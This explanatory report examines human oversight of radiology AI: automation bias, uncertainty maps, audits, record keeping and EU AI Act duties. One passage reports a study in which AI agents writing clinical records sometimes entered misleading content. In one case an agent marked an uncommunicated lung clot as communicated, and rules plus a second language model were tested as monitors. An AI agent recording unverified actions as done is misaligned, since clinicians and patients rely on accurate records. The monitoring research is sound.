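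Human review is needed because AI can be wrong about a scan even when it is highly certain. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* presents a cancer in a 52-year-old woman that the software would have dismissed with high certainty. The first radiologist also found nothing, and only the second radiologist's suspicion led to her recall.

Requiring human review may not lead to much checking in practice. In Germany's screening programme, the AI viewer offered a separate list of mammograms tagged as normal so that radiologists could read them quickly one after another, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A radiologist who reads that list less carefully comes close to letting the AI decide alone.

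Radiologists' responses to AI results also change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the software or begun to check it less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too broad a measure to reveal a modest number of missed clots or false alarms.

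For breast screening, the evidence best supports having one radiologist read every mammogram and using AI to decide which ones need a second radiologist. Letting AI alone read low-risk mammograms may prove safe, but a trial would have to show that.

### Where to set the alert threshold

Most detection software calculates a score and flags everything above a threshold. A lower threshold causes more false alarms but fewer silent misses, where the AI marks nothing although disease is present. In this invented example, the software scores mammograms from 0 to 100 for 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer.

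| | Flag scores of 60 or more | Flag scores of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 68 | 76 |
| Silent misses | 12 | 4 |
| Healthy women flagged | 300 | 1,000 |

Suppose radiologists find 90% of the cancers that the software flags and 39% of those it doesn't. The 39% is the median from Taib and colleagues' experiment. Radiologists would then find about 66 cancers with the higher threshold and 70 with the lower one. If they recall 5% of the healthy women whom the software flags, they would also recall 35 more healthy women with the lower threshold.

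Finding the four extra cancers depends on radiologists taking the additional alerts seriously. If the false alarms made them more dismissive and they found only 85% of flagged cancers, the total would fall back to about 66. More marks also take longer to check. Median reading time in Taib and colleagues' experiment rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more, according to AuntMinnie. Taib and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold that works best for radiologists and AI together, because the best threshold for the software alone may not suit its users.

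The department also has to check the threshold after an upgrade. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers.

### Confidence scores, reasons and warnings

A confidence score should help a radiologist decide how much weight to give the AI. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, participants could see the AI's confidence in each finding, and a red triangle appeared once confidence reached 60%. Participants who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of findings as present when its confidence was 55–59%, and 48% when it was 60–65%. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's output, the share rose from 25% to 40%. Such a small difference in confidence hardly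 justifies either increase, so the triangle probably influenced participants more than the number did.

Another idea is to make users give reasons. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports an experiment outside imaging in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to consider why it might be wrong. But users tended to find the most effective prompts frustrating. A radiologist who had to justify every accepted mark might soon start pasting in the same sentence. A department could instead ask for reasons only when the radiologist changes their first answer, though this still needs testing.

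AuntMinnieEurope reports that heat maps in the Milan experiment halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong categories they had seen first, from 36% to 18%. This is much more encouraging than most of the evidence on explanations. However, the researchers created the errors by changing the software's category. If the heat maps still reflected the original result, radiologists could have noticed a mismatch that a genuine AI mistake wouldn't produce.

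The Strasbourg study comes closest to testing a warning. Second readers corrected more first-reader errors when they knew whether the marks came from a person or the AI, with a reported correction rate of 19.1% compared with 13.6% when they didn't know. This supports labelling AI output clearly, but it doesn't show that a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" would help.

Training with planted errors is so far only a recommendation. So is making radiologists feel more accountable, which the Dratsch experiment's lead researcher suggested to RSNA. Filippo Pesapane, who led the Milan study, recommends training on common AI failures and on cases where radiologists and AI disagree. A department could do this safely with old scans by adding wrong marks to some and removing correct marks from others. It should leave most results unaltered, or radiologists may simply learn to reject the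 AI.

### A procedure for measurements

Most of these experiments tested findings, so the procedure below is a recommendation and not a tested protocol.

1. Check every automated measurement for gross errors. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, advises sonographers to treat the number as preliminary, check the calipers and the image plane, and measure again by hand if the placement looks doubtful.
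2. Measure blind, with the AI's line and number hidden, when the number will directly decide treatment or serve as the baseline for later scans, provided that repeating it takes only seconds.
3. Edit the AI contour when a volume would take too long to trace by hand and the edges are clear, as with the bladder. If the edges are unclear, trace two or three slices blind before looking at the AI's contour.
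4. For routine follow-up, measure again only when the result is close to a treatment threshold.

Whether a result counts as "close" to a treatment threshold should depend on how much repeated measurements differ in that department. Suppose doctors consider surgery when an artery reaches 55 mm, and 95% of repeated measurements differ by no more than 3 mm. A radiologist would then measure again if the AI's result was between 52 mm and 58 mm. A result of 44 mm would need only the check for gross errors, which still matters because a badly misplaced line could make a 56 mm artery measure 44 mm.

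The department should repeat measurements on both sides of the 55 mm threshold for surgery. If radiologists repeated only those of 55 mm or more, they would correct some that were too high but none that were too low, and some patients who needed surgery would go without it. If the two results are 54 mm and 56 mm, further measuring may not show which side of the threshold the true value is on, and the doctor should treat the patient as a borderline case.

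### Will trainees learn to find the AI's errors?

Radiologists learn what disease looks like by reading thousands of scans and finding out where they went wrong. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) worries that trainees who always see the AI's answer will get too little of this practice. Some skills might never develop, a problem called "never-skilling". Experienced radiologists also risk losing skills they already have.

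The concern that using AI weakens readers' own skills is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, junior residents found 61.6% of cancers with AI and 56.9% without it, while senior residents found 64.1% and 55.4%. These results show that AI helped residents while it was available, but not what they learned from it. In several experiments, less experienced readers also followed wrong AI suggestions more often, but their inexperience didn't come from using AI.

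When residents in Cîrlig and colleagues' study changed only their confidence in an answer after seeing the AI's result, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. This could hinder learning, because a trainee who becomes more confident out of trust in the AI may not have learned anything new about the image.

Wu suggests that trainees interpret images before seeing the AI's assessment and discuss cases where the AI failed, but also calls for research on whether such changes work. A good trial would randomise trainees to see the AI's output either from the start or only after recording their own interpretation. A year later, both groups would read new scans without AI, to measure how well they read alone, and then another set with some planted errors in the AI's output, to test whether they had learned to notice when it was wrong.

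## Can software show which outputs need checking?

Few departments have time to check every AI contour slice by slice, so it would help if software marked the results most likely to be wrong. Some programs estimate the uncertainty of each output, and other checks don't rely on the model's own confidence. These methods can pick out many doubtful results, but researchers have mostly tested the software on its own and rarely tested whether clinicians catch more errors with it.

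### How software estimates its own uncertainty

A segmentation network usually gives each voxel a probability of belonging to the structure, and the mask includes every voxel above 50%. The contour doesn't show whether a voxel inside it was at 51% or 99%. Displaying the probabilities would help, but a single network's probabilities are often too close to 0% or 100%, so developers look for better estimates.

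One method is to run the network many times with random changes. *Volumetric Directional Diffusion* (2026) describes software that draws several masks of the same structure, starting each from different random noise. If a share p of the masks include a voxel, its uncertainty is p × (1 − p). A voxel in 5 of 10 masks scores 0.25, the maximum, and a voxel in all 10 scores 0. Monte Carlo dropout, an older method, switches off random parts of the network on each run.

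Developers can also train several models separately, as an ensemble, and combine their outputs by voting. The voxels where those outputs differ are uncertain.

In evidential deep learning, the network outputs a whole distribution of probabilities for each voxel. It returns two numbers, e₁ for the evidence that the voxel is tumour and e₀ for the evidence that it isn't. The average probability of tumour is

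(e₁ + 1) / (e₁ + e₀ + 2)

The probability is 80% whether the evidence is 3 for and 0 against or 79 for and 19 against. But the standard deviation is 16 percentage points in the first case and 4 in the second, because the second estimate is based on much more evidence.

Software can colour each voxel by its uncertainty or combine these uncertainties into one score for the scan. *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026) removes the most uncertain voxels from the mask step by step and measures how quickly the mask shrinks. A mask that loses half its volume should be checked more closely than one that hardly changes. A simple average could hide a small, very uncertain area in a large organ. *SemiSAM-O1* (2026) discusses this risk, but in its own data, scans with a low average had hardly any highly uncertain voxels.

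### Calibration

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. Of 1,000 outputs with 90% confidence, about 900 should be correct. If only 700 are, the software is overconfident.

Software can be calibrated overall and still mislead clinicians about difficult cases. Suppose it assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 outputs. Of these, 800 are for large, clear lesions and 95% are correct, while 200 are for small, faint lesions and 70% are correct. In total, 900 outputs (760 + 140) are correct, which matches the 90% confidence, but three in ten outputs for small lesions are wrong. A department should therefore check calibration separately for the most difficult kinds of lesion.

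The software can give a volume as a range, such as 9 to 11 mL. A 95% range should contain the true volume in 95% of patients, and the share of patients for whom it does is called its coverage. A very wide range can easily achieve high coverage (*A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction*, 2026). A range of 0 to 10 litres, for example, would contain the volume of almost every kidney but would be useless to a clinician. *Evidential Deep Learning Ensembles for Uncertainty-Aware Segmentation and Volumetry*, a thesis on brain tumours with poorly defined edges, describes an ensemble that came close to 95% coverage but gave ranges that were probably too broad for clinical use.

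Higher coverage can also mean more work for the reviewer. In a test on artificial images, *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (2026) found that software marked 0.2% of voxels as ambiguous when the coverage target was 80%, and an average of 16.8% when the target was 95%.

Developers can correct a poorly calibrated range with conformal prediction, which uses past cases with known answers. Suppose a department has 99 old scans with reference volumes. It calculates the software's percentage error on each scan and ranks the errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 18%, a range of ±18% should cover the true volume in at least 95% of future patients, if they resemble the past patients.

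A ±18% range for every patient is wider than necessary when the contour is easy to draw. *Efficient Conformal Volumetry for Template-Based Segmentation* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and Balakrishnan, 2026) adjusts the range using information from the segmentation process. *ConRad* (2026) applies a similar method to other measurements taken from masks, and finds that using uncertainty near the edge narrows the ranges most.

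### From uncertain voxels to a range of volumes

Calculating a volume range from voxel probabilities as if the voxels were independent can make the range too narrow. Suppose 800 voxels certainly belong to a nodule and another 400 around its edge each have a 50% chance of belonging to it. The expected total is 1,000 voxels. If the 400 are independent, the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 10 voxels, so the 95% range is about 980 to 1,020 voxels, or ±2%.

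But if a contour is too far out at one point, it is usually too far out at neighbouring points as well. If the whole edge moves together, the nodule has either 800 or 1,200 voxels, a range of ±20%. Treating the voxels as independent makes the range ten times too narrow.

*Towards safe deep learning* (2018) gives the general formula for the variance of a volume, here measured in voxels:

Var(V) = Σᵢ Σⱼ cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

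The sum includes every pair of voxels, and each pair's covariance measures how much the two tend to be wrong together. Assuming that the voxels' errors are independent keeps only the terms that pair a voxel with itself. With 400 uncertain voxels, this keeps 400 terms and drops 159,600.

The truth is usually between the two extremes because, as *Theoretical analysis and experimental validation of volume bias* (2022) points out, opposite sides of a tumour can have separate errors. If the 400 voxels form 16 independent patches of 25, the 95% range is about 900 to 1,100, or ±10%.

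*Towards safe deep learning* assumes that all the voxels vary together, so it doesn't need to estimate every covariance, and then adjusts the volume ranges using cases with known volumes. *TriadNet* (Lambert, Forbes and colleagues, 2023) instead presents a network that estimates a brain lesion's volume and its range together in under a second.

### Uncertainty maps for meningiomas

Meningiomas grow from the membranes around the brain and often lie against large veins that look equally bright on MRI. In *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* (2026), Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues trained ensembles of five evidential models on 1,655 MRI scans from 788 patients at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

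The software draws three masks. The middle one includes voxels that are more likely than not to be tumour, the smallest includes only those that are very likely to be, and the largest includes any that could plausibly be. The volumes of the smallest and largest masks are the limits of the 95% range. These two masks move the whole tumour edge inward or outward together, which avoids the mistake of treating voxels as independent.

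The researchers tested the ranges on 68 UCSF scans from 43 other patients and on scans from 353 patients at Duke University.

| Method | Coverage of 95% ranges at UCSF | Coverage at Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of models with different designs | 93% | 73% |
| Ensemble of models with the same design | 87% | 61% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 66–72% | 18–21% |

At UCSF, the ranges from the ensemble with different designs contained close to the target of 95% of true volumes. At Duke, about 96 of the 353 true volumes fell outside the ranges, when only about 18 should have. The ensemble's contours still overlapped well with the reference at both hospitals, with a median Dice score of 0.93, even though its ranges were unreliable at Duke. The researchers suggest the ranges may have failed there partly because the skull had been digitally removed from the Duke scans.

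UCSF's announcement doesn't mention this drop in coverage. *Can Uncertainty Scores Help Experts Trust AI Brain Tumor Analysis?* (Krigel, 2026) describes the Duke results as confirming that the software works elsewhere. UCSF has applied for a patent on the method, so an independent test would be useful.

Guennoun and colleagues suggest using the ranges to separate real growth from measurement error, and in one example they treat overlapping ranges as consistent with stable disease. This rule could miss growth. Suppose a tumour measures 10 mL and later 11.7 mL, each with a 95% range of ±1 mL. The ranges overlap, but if the two errors are independent, the 95% range for their difference is ±√(1² + 1²), or ±1.4 mL. The 1.7 mL rise is therefore larger than measurement error would usually produce.

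The uncertainty maps highlighted sensible places, such as the border between a tumour and a vein. But the study evaluated only the software. No clinician reviewed contours with and without the maps, so nobody knows whether the maps would help clinicians find more errors.

In *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring*, Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested chest-contouring software that estimates its confidence in each voxel. They report that these estimates stayed calibrated on 112 patients from another hospital, though it was in the same country as the three that supplied the training data. In a study with 17 radiation oncologists, AI assistance cut contouring time by 75–80%. Junior oncologists' overlap with the reference also improved, but only to the level of the AI's unedited contours, so on average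 their review added nothing to the overlap score. The study's main results are for time and overlap, which can't show whether the uncertainty estimates helped anyone find a mistake.

### Reliability zones for mammograms

A mammography framework presented at the December 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) sorts cases by whether radiologists can rely on the AI result. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes three zones: reliable positive, reliable negative, and uncertain, for which radiologists should use their own judgement.

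Mean sensitivity was 95% with the framework (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, was 94.6% with the framework, 71.1% with standard AI and 66.4% without AI. Specificity did not differ significantly.

These figures appear to be for radiologists reading with each kind of help, so they are more relevant to practice than the meningioma results. However, Hall does not report how many radiologists or mammograms the study included, or how the radiologists did in each zone. The radiologists may have found more cancers because they trusted correct positive results more, without getting better at rejecting wrong ones. To show that the framework reduces automation bias, the researchers would have to report what radiologists did when the AI was wrong, especially when the framework had labelled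 the wrong result reliable.

The test also differed greatly from ordinary screening, which has about eight cancers per 1,000 women. A radiologist who cleared everyone in ordinary screening would have a negative predictive value of 99.2%. The test's value of 66.4% means a large share of the women in it had cancer. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, told Hall that the framework needs larger reader studies and tests in more varied populations.

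### Checks that don't use the model's confidence

A department can run a second model and flag scans where the two disagree. Suppose each model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about 10, and comparing them will reveal roughly 90 of the first model's errors. But if 50 of the scans lead both models to the same wrong answer, the comparison can reveal at most 50 of the first model's errors.

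Models trained on similar data can make the same errors. In the meningioma study, models of different designs often failed on different scans, which is a good reason to combine them. But all five learned from contours that an earlier network had drawn, and people had corrected only the clearly wrong parts. If the earlier network tended to place the tumor's edge slightly too far out, all five models could learn the same error and agree on the wrong edge.

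Programs can also share errors because they measure the same image. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *NGSE-Corr* that noise in a scan passes through every program that processes it. Even two models trained completely separately could mistake the same blurred vessel for tumour.

Rules can catch errors that another model might repeat. For example, software can reject a left kidney on the right side of the body or a liver in two separate pieces, though either could be correct in a patient with unusual anatomy. It can also compare a volume with the longest diameter in three dimensions, because no shape has a larger volume than a sphere of the same diameter. A tumour 12 mm across can't be larger than 0.9 mL, so a report of 9 mL must contain a mistake. The rule can't catch a volume that is too small, because a thin tumour 26 mm long could have a volume of 0.9 mL.

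Some contours need rules from outside the image. Radiotherapy often covers a clinical target volume, which includes tissue where cancer may have spread without being visible. A model's uncertainty about visible edges can't show whether it has included the right tissue. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (Buchner, Osuala and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that looks up current contouring guidelines for these cases.

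Comparing a measurement with the one from the prior scan can reveal a sudden jump. If a nodule measures 500 mm³, then 1,400 mm³, then 510 mm³, the middle volume is probably wrong. With only two scans, the jump could be growth or an error, so someone has to look at both contours. An error that affects both scans, such as including the same vessel each time, will not show up as a jump.

Software can also check whether a scan resembles the model's training scans. The simplest version compares details such as slice thickness, contrast timing and body part, while others compare the images themselves. At Duke, such a check could have flagged the missing skulls before anyone relied on the ranges. However, the model may still draw a good contour on an unusual scan or a bad one on an ordinary-looking scan.

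### Checking a drafted report

Text needs different checks. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested six AI agents, language models that can open records and write to them. The agents summarised how findings had been communicated, prepared drafts for cancer meetings and updated follow-up records. The researchers wrote 48 fictional cases and made a second version of 43 that included a plausible but misleading statement, such as the wrong side of the body in a transfer letter.

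Each agent completed all 91 versions three times, once with basic permissions only, once with 11 fixed rules, and once with the rules plus a second language model that checked each entry against the records. The fixed rules checked, for example, whether a cited report existed and was current.

In one case, a CT scan showed an unexpected blood clot in the lungs, and nobody had told the referring doctor. The previous day's X-ray report recorded a phone call about a different finding. An agent added the finding from the X-ray report to its summary of the CT and marked it as communicated. A rule blocked the entry because it cited the wrong examination, and the agent corrected the entry.

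Agents made at least one serious error in 19.4% of attempts with permissions only, 16.7% with rules, and 13.2% with rules and the language-model checker. Together, the rules and the checker reduced the rate of attempts with a serious error by about a third. The effect of the rules alone was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 6.1-point reduction to a 0.5-point increase.

About two thirds of the blocked entries would not have caused an error. The agents revised these themselves, but a radiologist who had to deal with them could soon tire of the false alarms. The checker was the same model as one of the six agents, so in some attempts it checked its own work. The study scored only software. It also used only text, so neither check could show whether a finding in a report was really on the scan.

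*An Agentic AI Workflow for Liver Lesion Segmentation and Structured Radiology Reporting* (Mansour, Elshenawy and colleagues, 2026) describes software that connects the report to the image more directly. The software contours the liver and its lesions on CT, and ordinary code calculates their volumes and dimensions from the resulting masks. A language model then arranges the numbers in a report. A final check compares each number with the calculated value and flags any without a source.

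This check should catch a language model that invents or miscopies a number, but it can't catch a wrong contour. In a test on 51 scans, the average Dice score was 0.95 for the liver and 0.63 for lesions. About 31% of the lesions that the software marked were not in the reference, but their volumes would still pass the check. The software also missed about 24% of the real lesions, which left no number to check.

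Even a correctly sourced number may not be the measurement a reader expects. The software measures a lesion by the sides of a box drawn around it and aligned with the scan's axes. A narrow lesion with a longest diameter of 20 mm would measure about 14 mm by 14 mm if it lay diagonally across a slice. The researchers did not test the accuracy of the finished reports or whether radiologists found them easier to verify.

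### Linking each sentence to a place in the scan

A drafted sentence is easier to check if the software also marks where the finding appears on the scan. Developers can train and test such software on ReXGroundingCT, a public collection of chest CT scans. Annotators, medical students and radiologists spent more than a year marking where findings from existing reports appear on these scans, and a certified radiologist checked the markings, according to the Dutch outlet ICT&health.

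The collection links a phrase such as "small nodule in the right upper lobe" to a mask of the voxels that form the nodule. It has 16,301 markings on 3,142 scans, according to *Decouple and Reason* (2026). An earlier collection, *RadGenome-Chest CT* (2024), links each sentence only to an anatomical region, so a radiologist would still have to search that region for the nodule.

Developers are using ReXGroundingCT to train models that write reports with locations, including the one in *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (2026). But locating the findings is still difficult. *Instance-Guided Report Anchoring for Text-Free 3D Abnormality Segmentation in Chest CT* (2026) reports an average Dice score of 0.31 and a hit rate of 74% for its method. A hit can be a very loose match. *Decouple and Reason* counts any mark with a Dice score of at least 0.1, so a 53-voxel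 mark inside a 1,000-voxel finding would count as a hit.

A rough mark may still take a radiologist to the right slice, which is often enough to confirm a nodule but not to check a volume. It can't help with sentences that say a finding is absent. A mark, like a heat map, can also look plausible without showing what the model used to write the sentence.

### Ranking tools without a true value

Departments choosing between measurement tools often have no true values to test them against. Liu and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, developed a method that ranks tools using only their measurements of the same group of patients. It assumes that each tool follows a straight line:

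measured value = slope × true value + bias + random error

The method also assumes that the true values across the group follow a distribution with a flexible shape. A computer then finds the slopes, biases and random errors that make the recorded measurements most likely, allowing for errors that the tools share.

The ranking divides each tool's random error by its slope, and a lower ratio means a more precise tool. Suppose tool A has a slope of 1 and a random error of 10 mL, while tool B has a slope of 0.5 and a random error of 6 mL. Tool B has the smaller error, but its measurements change by only half as much as the true volume does. Its ratio is therefore 12 mL, compared with 10 mL for tool A, so tool A is more precise.

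The researchers tested the method on simulated patients receiving a radioactive treatment for prostate cancer that had spread to the bones. With 50 patients, it ranked three tools correctly in 91% of trials and identified the most precise one in 95%. With 200 patients, it ranked them correctly in every trial. WashU suggests that doctors and regulators could use the method, but it still needs testing on real patients.

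Ranking tools by precision can't verify one patient's result. A tool with a typical random error of 10 mL could be off by 1 mL for one patient and 25 mL for another, and the method doesn't show which patient has the larger error. The ranking also ignores bias, so a tool that always adds 20 mL could come first.

### Confident errors and unflagged cases

An uncertainty flag can't catch errors made with high confidence. If every model in an ensemble misses a second tumour, each gives the tumour's voxels a tumour probability near zero, and the uncertainty map is blank there. Even when confidence is correctly calibrated, about 100 of every 10,000 outputs with 99% confidence are wrong.

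*A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI* recommends using uncertainty maps to review contours because uncertain areas are the most likely to contain mistakes. This is a sensible way to decide where to look first, but clinicians may then look less carefully everywhere else. Readers in Taib and colleagues' study similarly found fewer cancers when the AI had missed them.

Suppose software draws 1,000 contours, of which 100 are wrong, and a clinician reviewing them without flags finds 50 of the errors. Now suppose the software flags 200 of the contours, including 60 of the wrong ones, and the clinician studies these closely and finds 48 of the 60 errors. If the clinician still finds half of the 40 unflagged errors, the total rises to 68. If the clinician stops checking unflagged contours, the total is 48, two fewer than without flags.

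The result depends heavily on how many errors the software flags. If it had flagged only 40 of the 100 errors and the clinician had found 32 of those, the clinician would have needed to find another 18 among the unflagged contours to catch as many as without the flags.

A department can estimate how many errors its software fails to flag by having clinicians check a random sample of unflagged results as carefully as the flagged ones. In the example with 60 flagged errors, 40 of the 800 unflagged contours (5%) are wrong. A random sample of 60 unflagged contours would include at least one of these errors about 95% of the time, though the clinician would still have to recognise it.

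## What must be recorded, and who answers for an accepted error?

A clinician can check a random sample of old contours only if the department kept them. To reconstruct an AI measurement, a later reviewer needs:

- the exact set of images that the software measured, because one scan can produce several sets with different slice thicknesses and kernels
- the AI's original mask
- the edited mask, if anyone changed the original
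- the reported number, with its unit and the lesion it describes
- the software's name and version
- its settings, including any point or box that the user placed to guide it
- the clinician's first answer, if they gave one before seeing the AI's, and their final answer
- who changed what, and when

A program may overwrite the original mask when someone edits the contour. The clinician's first answer is even easier to lose, because nobody needs it to finish the report.

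### One tumour volume, from scan to report

Suppose a patient with a liver tumour has a CT scan in March. The software marks 21,224 voxels of 0.49 mm³ each as tumour, a volume of 10.4 mL. The radiologist sees that the contour includes part of a neighbouring vessel, removes 2,653 voxels and reports 9.1 mL. In September, the software measures the tumour at 11.0 mL, and a different radiologist accepts the measurement without changes. The tumour seems to have grown by 21%, and the oncologist asks a colleague to check the growth before changing the treatment.

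If the hospital kept only the two numbers, the colleague can confirm the percentage but can't see what either volume includes. Contouring both scans again would give a new answer for the patient but wouldn't explain the old numbers.

A screenshot of each contour adds little because it shows only one slice. If the vessel meets the tumour on a different slice, both contours will look fine in the screenshots. The colleague also can't scroll through the scan, hide the contour to see the edge underneath, or count the voxels from a screenshot.

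With the images and both final masks, the colleague can see that the vessel is inside the September contour but outside the March one. Without the 1.3 mL of vessel, the September volume is 9.7 mL. The measured growth is therefore about 7%, which could easily be measurement error.

The original masks show that most of the apparent growth came from an edit that one radiologist made and the other didn't. The AI included the vessel both times, and its own volumes rose by only 6%, from 10.4 mL to 11.0 mL. Without the original March mask, the colleague might have blamed a software update.

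The radiologists' first answers could also help the colleague. If the September radiologist wrote "stable" before seeing the AI's volume and "growing" afterwards, the AI's number probably changed the conclusion.

### Screenshots, segmentations and structured reports

Hospitals store medical images in DICOM, a standard format that lets scanners and viewers from different companies exchange files. Each file has a header with details such as the patient's identity and the pixel spacing. The files go into the hospital's image archive, usually called PACS.

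A screenshot can also be a DICOM file, but it stores the contour and the number only as pixels. No program can recover the mask from those pixels, although a person can still read "9.1 mL".

A DICOM segmentation object stores the mask itself. It records which voxels belong to the structure, where the mask lies in the patient, which images it came from, and whether a person, software or both drew it. A viewer that supports the format can lay the mask over the original images, show or hide it, and recount the voxels.

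A DICOM structured report stores the measurement as data. For the March scan, it could hold a code for "volume", the value 9.1, the unit millilitres, and links to the mask and the images. It can also give the tumour a permanent identifier, so software can find the same tumour in later reports. Another field shows whether a named person has verified the contents.

Neither object creates a full history by itself. When a radiologist edits a mask, the software has to save the result as a new object and the department has to keep the old one. To preserve the radiologist's first answer, the software has to save it before showing the AI's.

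A field marked "verified" also shows only that someone signed. Gitau (2026) recommends in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that clinicians explicitly confirm each AI recommendation before it enters the medical record. Also recording how long the clinician had the contour open would make the confirmation more informative, because it would reveal reviews that were too short, such as three seconds for 300 slices.

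It is unclear how many hospitals keep these objects. *Radiologist burnout*, a review of AI's effects on radiologists' work, says that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on archived images. These records preserve what the AI marked, but an auditor may find a mark on an image no more useful than a screenshot.

Measurements can be in the archive and still be hard to reach. According to Stanford 3DQ Lab's *Automated Extraction of Measurements*, staff used to measure vessels in 3D imaging software and then type the results into a web portal, which took time and risked typing errors. Working with the software's vendor, the lab found that the saved files already contained the measurements, in a part of the DICOM header that users couldn't see. The lab now extracts them automatically and can recover old measurements in bulk because it had archived the files.

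The lab does not report how many typing errors this prevented. Its DICOM files held the right numbers, but in a form that other programs could not use until someone wrote software to extract them. This suggests that a department should check what a DICOM file contains before relying on it.

### Auditing accepted and rejected results

The simplest audit reviews only the results that clinicians rejected, because when a clinician and the AI disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But it misses every AI error that clinicians accepted.

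Suppose software measures one volume on each of 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. Radiologists reject 60 of the wrong volumes and 30 of the right ones. An auditor who reviews only the 90 rejected volumes will find 60 errors and conclude that the software is wrong on 6% of scans. The true figure is 10%, because the other 40 errors are among the 910 accepted volumes. Less careful checking would lower the auditor's estimate further, making the software look better, as it also does with acceptance rates.

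The department therefore has to sample accepted results as well. If reviewers re-measure 150 of the 910 accepted volumes and find seven wrong, the best estimate is that about 42 of the 910 are wrong. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 17 to 85, so a sample of this size gives only a rough estimate. The reviewers should measure without seeing the AI's contour or the radiologist's.

Checking findings also requires a sample of scans on which both the AI and the radiologist reported nothing. Errors in these scans can be rare. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* cites studies in which radiologists disagreed on 1–3% of chest X-rays in a mix of cases like that in daily practice. At that rate, a reviewer who reread 100 ordinary X-rays might find only one to three disagreements, some of them unimportant.

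The same paper evaluates AI as a second reader that looks for missed findings, which could make such an audit more efficient. A department that already uses AI for the first reading would need a different program for the audit, because the same one would probably miss the same findings. Biopsies, operations and later scans can also reveal errors that everyone missed, though often only after months.

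### What should happen after a radiologist rejects a result?

At the European Congress of Radiology on 5 March 2026, radiologists discussed AI findings that clinicians reject. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports that the radiologist Peter Mildenberger is piloting a way to reject an AI result from within the PACS. Sergey Morozov, an AI consultant, said that "there should be somebody who will check what's actually rejected".

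Hugh Harvey, a radiologist at the consultancy Hardian Health, thought trends mattered more than single cases. He said that a department has an AI problem if all its radiologists consistently disagree with the AI, but that if only one does, the problem may be that radiologist.

The first half of Harvey's rule is sensible, but the second half could mislead a department with widespread automation bias. Suppose the AI is wrong on 8% of scans. Nineteen radiologists each reject 2% of its results, and one rejects 8%. The outlier may be the only person who is checking properly, or may be rejecting correct results. The rejection rate is the same in both cases, so someone has to review the rejected scans, as Morozov said.

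Harvey also said that radiologists who use AI may see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of reports, and that vendors should collect all of them, including the harmless ones. That range is one speaker's estimate, not a measured rate. At 5%, a department that runs AI on 200 scans a day would have ten discrepancies to report daily. Busy radiologists won't search the documentation for an email address each time, so Harvey wants vendors to let them report problems from the software they already use.

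Harvey pointed out that radiology AI looks extremely safe in the published data because so few people report problems. Published safety reports are therefore weak evidence of how safe the AI is. Some attendees also worried that a recorded disagreement could later count against the radiologist.

Morozov recommended a governance committee with the power to act on the results, for example by retraining staff, contacting the vendor or withdrawing the software. He also described monitoring systems that could alert people to unusual patterns or retrain the AI automatically. Automatic retraining would need particular care, because software trained on contours that radiologists had accepted would learn any errors they missed as correct.

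### What the EU rules require

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), guidance that EU device authorities wrote with the EU's AI board, medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. This includes all devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, and class I devices with a measuring function. The guidance isn't legally binding.

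The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight. Makers must design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Article names.

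Awareness is a weak safeguard if it means only a warning on the screen. Article 14 does not require makers to show that clinicians catch a particular share of the AI's errors. It also doesn't require a second person to check a medical result. The Act requires a second check only for AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

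These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved their start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But makers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. How much this affects public hospitals will depend on whether they count as public authorities.

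Hospitals have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*, starting on the same date. They must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately, first to the maker and then to the authorities.

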